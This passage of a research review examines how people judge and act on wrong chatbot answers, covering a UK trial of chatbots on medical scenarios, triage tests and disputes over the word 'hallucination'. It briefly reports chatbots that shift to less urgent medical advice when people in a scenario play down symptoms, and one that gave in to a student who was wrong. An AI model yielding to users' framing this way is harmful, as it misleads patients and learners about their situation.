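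This difference leads laboratory studies to overstate how readily people accept AI answers, but perhaps not by much, because people make little use of sources even when they have them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared several chatbots and found the most checking with ChatGPT, whose users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, nearly a third of participants never opened a non-AI website.

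That experiment may itself overstate how often people check answers. Most people who began it left after the introduction because they would have had to install a browser extension, and those who agreed to have their browsing recorded may not be typical. However, Yazan and colleagues suspect that some participants used a separate window to avoid the tracking, in which case the experiment would have missed some checks.

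### Feedback and repeated use

Some experiments reveal the right answer within seconds, but Jones and colleagues give several reasons why this seldom happens in everyday life. The result of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes, so the applicant can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was one of them. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

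Feedback made students trust a bad assistant less and a good one more. An experiment with instant feedback will therefore understate how long people keep believing a bad chatbot, and may overstate how readily they believe a good one's first wrong answer. How much useful feedback people get in everyday life is still disputed.

Most experiments also last less than an hour. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), each participant saw a single conversation between a user and a chatbot, so the results describe first impressions. People who use the same chatbot every day may grow careless after many right answers, and laboratory results would then understate how often they accept what it says. They may also learn where it tends to fail. Repetition without feedback changed little in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but five conversations can't show how people would behave after five months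 of use.

Relationships that appear in a single session may weaken with repeated use. Yazan and colleagues, for example, found that people who trusted chatbots more checked them less, but *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found no link between trust and checking in a survey of 153 people, about two-thirds of whom used chatbots daily. Frequent users may check certain things out of habit, however much they trust the chatbot. But most respondents were students, many in computing or engineering, and they may have described their habits inaccurately.

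Adding up these differences can't correct the 73%, because several have opposite effects and hardly any have an estimated size that applies to everyday use. Comparisons within an experiment can also fail to hold outside it. In the experiment with the fictional Theta, for example, the best form of answer depended on how often the AI was wrong.

### A trial with medical scenarios

Researchers can make a task more realistic and see what changes. The most informative example is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read a description of symptoms and imagined having them at home. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

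Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected responses until they had 600 from each of four groups.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers did not plant errors, and participants wrote their own messages to the chatbot. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to each model.

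| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in fewer than about 48% of cases.

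When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but they mentioned one to participants in only about 69%. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the problem.

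The models also contributed to this loss. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came between the conversation and the final answer, where the figure fell from about 69 cases to fewer than 35. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because a response counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which gave people who listed fewer conditions fewer chances to be right.

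An experiment that gives people a prewritten question and its answer cannot detect the first loss. The second loss is partly under-reliance, since people left out correct conditions that the chatbot had suggested. Someone who knew only that people follow most of a chatbot's wrong answers would not have predicted this under-reliance.

Other substitutes for real users also failed to reflect how real people performed. Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient and talk to the same models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, both higher than the real participants. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard. The models' scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide, with some scores above 80% corresponding to human scores below 20%.

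The trial still differed from real health decisions in several ways. Participants were paid £2.25 each, felt no pain or fear, and faced no consequences if they chose wrongly. The scenarios described the symptoms clearly, along with some irrelevant details, whereas a real patient has to notice the symptoms first and can look, press and wait to see whether the pain gets worse. Participants assigned a chatbot had to use it at least once, and all the scenarios involved common conditions. Fear might make people more careful or more eager for reassurance, so it isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse.

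### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and no one seems to have published a replication with human participants and newer models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still cites the trial as evidence about users. It uses the term "preformulation gap" for what is lost before a patient puts a question into words. Doctors close this gap by asking about the patient's history. In an older study it cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

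Researchers have tested newer systems, but without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 clinical scenarios, each presented once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as laboratory results. For more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms.

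The format of the test affects such results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on 17 scenarios in two formats. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time in an exam-like format and 70.1% of the time when the scenarios read like messages from patients. An artificial task can therefore misrepresent how well the AI performs, as well as how people use it.

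When given all the facts, the models in Bean and colleagues' trial already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add little there. A chatbot that asks for missing facts might help more. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) presents one, called Wayfinding AI, and reports a test with 130 people who brought their own health questions. Participants preferred it to the model it was based on and found its questions more relevant. The task was realistic, but their preference doesn't show whether they ended up with the right answer.

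### Designs between the laboratory and the field

In experience sampling, researchers contact people at random moments or soon after an event and ask what they are doing or thinking. Researchers could use phone notifications to ask chatbot users, shortly after some of their conversations, whether they believed the answer and what they plan to do. They could ask some users often and others rarely to see whether the questions themselves make people warier. No published study seems to have followed AI errors in this way. *Tailored to you* (2026) comes closest. It followed people through repeated chatbot use, took some measures daily and included over-reliance among its outcomes. Its main results held when the researchers adjusted for how often participants used AI elsewhere.

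Specialists can also check real conversations afterwards, with the users' consent. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) shows that this is feasible. The researchers examined 800 answers from 400 real conversations and found errors in 251, or 31.4%. Of these, 157 contradicted known facts, 85 conflicted with what the user had written, and nine conflicted with earlier parts of the conversation. The 31.4% figure isn't a current error rate, and the study did not establish what the users believed, which researchers could find out by asking each user.

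Randomised changes to a live product can show what causes a change in behaviour. Agarwal and Sen made such a change from outside the product by hiding Google's AI summaries from some people. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did so inside the Google Health app, with people preparing for their own medical appointments. Some used a basic health chatbot, while others used an agent that gathered background information, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. All versions ran on the same model and differed only in their hidden instructions.

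| | Basic chatbot | Structured agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors rated the preparation as comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Users felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

The doctors did not know which version they were rating. Doctors and users both preferred the structured agent on average, but the two groups' ratings of individual conversations were not significantly correlated. A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that a particular conversation was good, which also weakens the evidence from Wayfinding AI. The trial did not measure whether users accepted wrong statements.

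Such a study can also lose many participants. In this one, 802 of the 5,960 people who enrolled had conversations that qualified for the analysis. Users completed the first survey for 460 of the 866 conversations and the follow-up survey two weeks later for 95.

Researchers can test the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, on a live platform. Epping and colleagues did so on DiagnosUs, where people compete to label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Among the extra images that came with feedback, the share was 20% for some people and 50% for others. People in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. A chatbot company could hardly copy this design in ordinary conversations, because it would have to give people wrong answers on purpose.

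Relying on natural errors avoids that problem but requires a very large study. Suppose researchers want to know what users did with 100 wrong answers, and 3% of answers are wrong. Specialists would have to check about 3,300 answers given to users who replied to a survey. In the Google Health app, users replied to the two-week survey after 11% of conversations. At that rate, the researchers would need about 30,000 conversations.

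## What reviews of the word "hallucination" say about users

Thousands of papers already mention AI "hallucinations", and reviewing them may be quicker than measuring what people do with wrong answers, which takes a great deal of time and money. Many of these reviews are terminology-based, which means that the reviewers search databases for a word, collect the papers that use it and compare their definitions. The method works well for questions about language, such as whether doctors and engineers mean the same thing by "hallucination". How much it reveals about the people who read AI answers depends on what the definitions describe and which papers the search finds.

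### From 3,753 records to 333 definitions

In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) carried out one of the broadest reviews of the word "hallucination". They searched 14 databases, covering medicine, computing and other fields, for records from January 2013 to 1 October 2023. They adjusted the search terms and the parts of each paper searched to suit each database.

The number of records found depended heavily on how each database was searched. In Scopus, a large index of research from all fields, searching everything returned 1,445 records, searching titles, abstracts and introductions returned 483, and searching abstracts alone returned 49. Google Scholar returned 17,000 records, too many to read, so the search was narrowed to exact phrases, which returned 89.

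The reviewers counted 3,753 records in total, although their figures for the individual databases add up to 3,747. They then searched the papers for definitions of AI hallucination in connection with LLMs, excluding other meanings, such as the voices that some psychiatric patients hear. That left 333 records, about 9% of the total. Some of these used a definition from an earlier paper, so there are fewer than 333 independent definitions.

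Maleki and colleagues found no agreed definition of "hallucination". In computer vision, the word originally described a useful process, adding plausible pixels to sharpen a blurred image. In machine translation, one paper uses it for fluent output unrelated to the input, and another for output that contains more information than the reference text. A paper on question answering uses it for the tendency of LLMs to generate false statements. If a chatbot translates a railway notice and correctly adds that the ticket office closes on Sundays, the addition is a hallucination if the word means extra information, but not if it means a false statement.

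The researchers also sorted the 333 records by field. Academia (88) and health (82) made up just over half. They had ChatGPT 3.5 extract the key points of the definitions in each field. Its summaries are much alike, and nearly all mention a departure from facts or from the source. Some of that similarity may come from how ChatGPT summarises, so the individual definitions are better evidence of how usage varies.

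Many authors avoid the word. The alternatives in the review include "confabulation", "delusion", "fabrication", "factual errors", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization". Several papers that use one of these terms don't define it either.

Venkit and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. They audited 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners, and they too found that the meaning of "hallucination" varies from paper to paper. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found the share of papers defining the word has fallen since 2021, and that about 40% of the researchers surveyed preferred "fabrication".

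*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) adds that the audit reveals a gap between researchers' definitions and the experience of "affected users". That claim goes further than a survey of practitioners can support. People who work with language models may well disagree with published definitions, but their answers are little evidence of what happens when somebody asks a model whether a train ticket is refundable.

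The newest audit, by Kim, Gal and colleagues, covers 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from a model's expressions of uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

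### How researchers classify hallucinations

The oldest common distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, comes from work on automatic summaries, which are compared with the document being summarised. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an article that says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary that says China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination, because the article neither supports nor contradicts this. An extrinsic hallucination can be true and may even be helpful.

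A related distinction is between faithfulness, or agreement with the source provided, and factuality, or agreement with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends faithfulness to the user's instructions, so an answer that ignores the question can also count as a hallucination. If the traveller asks for a summary of a year-old page of the operator's conditions, which gives the refund fee as £10 when it is now £15, a summary that repeats the £10 figure is faithful but not factual.

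| Fee in the chatbot's summary | Faithful to the page? | Factually right? |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | Yes | No |
| £15 | No | Yes |
| £20 | No | No |

By Ji and colleagues' definitions, the £15 answer is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source, yet it is the only figure that would help the traveller. The £10 answer is faithful to the source but would mislead them. Similarly, in February 2025, Google's AI summary presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) calls this a hallucination, although the claim came from a real page.

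*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) offers a way to settle such cases by defining hallucination as an inaccurate model of the world that becomes visible to the user. It requires researchers to say beforehand which world they mean, what information the AI could see, and which source prevails when two conflict. The hallucination is £10 if the operator's current rules prevail and £15 if the pasted page does. The user's only role in this definition is to receive the error, whether or not they notice it.

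Kim, Gal and colleagues classify errors by what happens when someone asks the question differently. They ask a model each question in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and settings but no extra hints. If any version produces the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation". If the model never gets it right but sometimes expresses uncertainty, Kim, Gal and colleagues don't count the error as a hallucination.

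### Objections to the word

Ji and colleagues chose the word "hallucination" because in psychology it means an unreal perception that feels real. They saw a similarity to text that reads fluently, seems to rest on a real source and is hard to recognise as wrong at first glance.

Psychiatrists have objected to the word on two grounds. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, whose argument Maleki and colleagues summarise, point out that an LLM has no senses and therefore can't misperceive anything. Its errors come from its training data and the user's prompt. They also argue that the word stigmatises people with schizophrenia by naming a machine's faults after a symptom of their illness. They would prefer specific labels such as "non sequitur", which might also help developers find the cause of an error, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*.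 *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* (Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, 2023) shares the concern about stigma and suggests the term "AI misinformation".

The most popular replacement from psychiatry is "confabulation", which means a false memory that a person unknowingly produces to fill a gap. An essay in Undark (2023) calls it more apt because an LLM has no sense impressions, and warns that the word "hallucination" encourages people to think AI works much like a brain. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, also argue that a more accurate metaphor would help researchers and the public understand these systems.

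de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree that "confabulation" is better for chatbots but partly defend "hallucination" for speech recognition. Whisper, a program that turns speech into text, sometimes writes down words during silence or background noise, much as some people hear voices in ambiguous sounds. They stress that the likeness lies in the behaviour and that the program experiences nothing.

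"Confabulation" doesn't remove the stigma, since it also describes a symptom. Researchers also disagree about its meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues define it as an error that persists through every rephrasing. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports another definition, an error that comes and goes arbitrarily when someone repeats the same question. A chatbot that gave the right refund rule on one attempt and a wrong one on the next would be confabulating by the second definition but not the first. The Moses question changes category too, because de Boer and colleagues use it as an example of confabulation.

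Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, reject both terms. Dolan (2024), in *Scholars*, reports that they propose calling the errors "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. "Bullshit" is a better description of how an LLM works than "hallucination". But it fits an LLM's true sentences equally well, so it can't help anyone pick out the wrong ones.

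Müller and colleagues take these criticisms seriously but reply that users will meet confident falsehoods whatever researchers call them, and will have to decide what to do. The critics make a good case that the word is inaccurate, but their claim that it misleads the public is harder to assess because they rely on argument and haven't compared people who read about "hallucinations" with people who read about "errors".

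### One label, different outcomes

Reviews of hallucination often classify errors and then make claims about how readers behave. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* divides medical errors into types, then says that users "may accept them uncritically" because the text is fluent and seems credible. That expectation is reasonable, but the support for it comes from the experiments with planted errors and not from the list of types, which would be the same if every user checked every answer.

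The label "hallucination" determines little, as the five cases below show. The chatbot states something false in three and something true in two.

| What the chatbot writes | Hallucination? | What the user notices | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citation to a report that doesn't exist | Yes | Nothing, because they never open it | Nothing |
| A wrong deadline for appealing against a parking fine | Yes | Nothing | Appeals too late |
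| The wrong lead actor in a favourite film | Yes | The error, at once | Carries on chatting |
| The right deadline for the appeal | No | An error that isn't there | Believes a friend's wrong date and appeals too late |
| The right deadline, counted from the date on the letter | No | Nothing | Counts from the day the letter arrived and appeals too late |

A researcher could classify the citation, the wrong deadline and the wrong actor as factual hallucinations, although only the deadline caused harm. A count of hallucinations would also miss the two people who appealed late after a correct answer. People make such mistakes in practice, as in the British medical trial, where they left out correct conditions that the chatbot had suggested.

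Müller and colleagues trace the problem to the categories in taxonomies, which describe how a text relates to a reference, such as a source document or the facts, but not how it relates to the reader. A cautiously worded error that a user notices and ignores can therefore get the same label as a confident one that a user acts on.

Some definitions also include the text's possible effects. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* cites one that covers incorrect or misleading medical information that could harm clinical decisions or patients. Someone can still apply this definition by judging only the text and what might follow from it, without observing a doctor or a patient.

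Kim, Gal and colleagues also consider the reader. They restrict "hallucination" to confident errors because, they argue, a confident error gives the reader no cue to check, but they tested models, not readers. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues support part of this reasoning, since people believed answers less when the wording expressed less confidence. But people also have other reasons to check, including high stakes and what they already know. For example, someone who has seen a film can spot an error about its cast even when the chatbot sounds confident.

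Even so, classifying an error can help predict whether a particular check would work. If the wrong deadline is a confabulation in Kim, Gal and colleagues' sense, rephrasing the question to the same chatbot will produce another wrong answer. If it is a semantic illusion, rephrasing may produce the right answer, but probably not on the first try. For a typical question of this kind, the study's two main models, from the Gemma and Llama families, answered only 17% and 13% of the paraphrases correctly.

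### Papers the search leaves out

A review can only report on the papers its search finds, and much of the best evidence about users comes from papers that describe wrong answers in other words. Shaw and Nave used puzzles, Marcoccia and colleagues used film questions, and Jones and colleagues used persuasive assistants to measure how often people follow an AI's errors. Marcoccia and colleagues refer to "AI advice", and Jones and colleagues to assistants that are "consistently wrong". None of the three papers has "hallucination" in its title, so a title search for the word, like the one Kim, Gal and colleagues used, would miss them all.

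Later steps in a review can remove such studies even if the search finds them. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, searched for several phrases, including the broad "reliability of large language models", and found 157 papers. They excluded papers without a "substantive technical contribution", a rule that could easily shut out an experiment on human judgement. The largest single loss was 58 papers whose full text they couldn't get. Only 30 papers remained.

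Lamba and colleagues sort these papers into cause, detection, mitigation and prevention, none of which covers what a user does with an answer. In this literature, "detection" usually means a technical method for finding errors in a model's output, so a high detection rate doesn't show whether people notice the errors.

Ordinary users don't necessarily use the researchers' word either, and Massenon and colleagues searched app reviews for everyday phrases such as "made up".

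### What a shared definition is good for

Searching the full text of papers partly solves the problem of missing papers. Maleki and colleagues did this in some databases, including two major computing libraries. Such a search would find an experiment on AI advice even if it mentioned hallucinations only in the introduction. But Maleki and colleagues kept only papers that defined the word, so a passing mention would not have been enough. Their search also ended in October 2023, before researchers had published most experiments on how people rely on LLMs.

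A stronger argument for these reviews is that nobody can count the errors users meet without deciding what counts as an error. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, the share of faulty answers falls from 31% to 20% if only contradictions of known facts count. Both figures are correct, but a researcher measuring what share of wrong answers people accept would get a different result from each. Users may also notice an answer that conflicts with what they wrote more easily than a false fact, so the definition could affect the acceptance rate as well as the error rate.

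Experiments need definitions for the same reason. Before testing whether a warning helps people spot false answers, Nahar and colleagues compared the definitions in eleven earlier works. They used false answers that GPT-3.5 had written on request, and justified calling them hallucinations by pointing out that researchers also insert false statements by hand into datasets for testing hallucination detectors. The finding about the warning doesn't depend on this choice of word, though a stricter reader could object that a model that writes a falsehood on request has only followed its instructions.

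### Connecting the errors to their readers

Shao offers a framework that treats the two sides together, borrowing the terms "supply" and "demand" from communication research. Supply covers how an AI comes to produce false statements, including gaps in its training data, the opacity of its training and weak filtering of its output. Demand covers how people interpret and react to them, at three levels:

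- Individuals may trust a fluent, confident tone or lack the skills to check.
- Groups may pass an error on or reject it.
- Institutions such as the news media have to deal with errors that have no identifiable author to hold responsible.

In one of Shao's examples, which resembles the refund case, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the dispute ended in a legal ruling. Researchers could study why the chatbot got the rule wrong (the supply side) or why the customer believed it (the demand side).

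Shao acknowledges that the two sides overlap, because a vague question like the traveller's can help produce the error. Shao also calls the persuasiveness of hallucinations speculative and the framework provisional. The framework organises research questions and contains no new measurements of users.

Müller and colleagues did collect judgements from users. Their System Hallucination Scale is a questionnaire with ten statements about a chatbot's answers, two for each of five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. One statement in each pair is favourable and the other unfavourable. People rate each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the score for a topic is

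(favourable rating − unfavourable rating) ÷ 4

If someone agrees (+1) that the answers were factually reliable and disagrees (−1) that the chatbot often made things up, the chatbot gets 0.5 for accuracy. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the overall score is the average of the five scores.

The researchers tested the scale on 193 adults with no professional experience in AI. Each tried and rated two of five free chatbots, producing 386 ratings. With help from student experimenters, participants wrote questions whose answers they could check themselves and trick questions based on false premises, such as one about the career of a chemist who doesn't exist.

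The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for presentation. In 23% of the ratings, people agreed that the chatbot often produced false information, and in 44% that it presented false information in a confident and misleading way. They seem to have been bothered more by how hard the errors were to recognise than by their number. The trick questions make these scores a poor guide to everyday use.

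The scale measures perceived reliability, and Müller and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right. A user who misses every error will give a high score, so a higher score could mean a chatbot makes fewer mistakes or more convincing ones. The researchers propose comparing the ratings with experts' checks of the same conversations, and say the scale would need a new name or structure if the two hardly correlate.

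A further weakness is that people must rate whether false information was "easy to recognize" even if they noticed none. If they disagree with this and with the paired statement that the chatbot presented falsehoods confidently, they score 0, as if they had mixed feelings. This may be one reason why the two ratings were consistent least often on this topic.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) reports what the term means to users in their own words. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at a university in Abu Dhabi to describe hallucinations they had seen, how they recognise them and why they occur.

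Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems concerned wrong or invented sources. The students' other comments described vague or incomplete answers, ignored attachments, mistakes repeated after correction, and a chatbot that gave in when the student was wrong. Some of these problems fit a broad research definition of hallucination that includes failures to follow instructions. But a vague answer may contain nothing false, so a survey of how often people encounter "hallucinations" may count much more than false statements.

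Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that invented sources came up so often because they are easy to confirm, which also helps explain why courts record them. When students described how they recognise a hallucination, more than half of their comments referred to impressions, such as an answer that "doesn't make sense". The other 46% mentioned some form of checking, but three in ten of those meant going back to the same model. Only about a third of all the comments described a check against something else, such as lecture notes, another source or a test run of the code. Two students said they couldn't identify hallucinations at all.

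Many students correctly explained that an LLM predicts likely words. Others thought that it looks up answers in a database and invents something when it finds nothing, or that hallucinations come from a bug in the code. Someone who believes in the database may expect errors only on obscure subjects, although models also make mistakes about well-documented facts. The study recorded what students wrote and didn't test them on real answers, so it can't show whether they acted on such beliefs. Shoufan and Esmaeil propose an experiment that would teach students how LLMs produce text and then measure whether they catch more errors.
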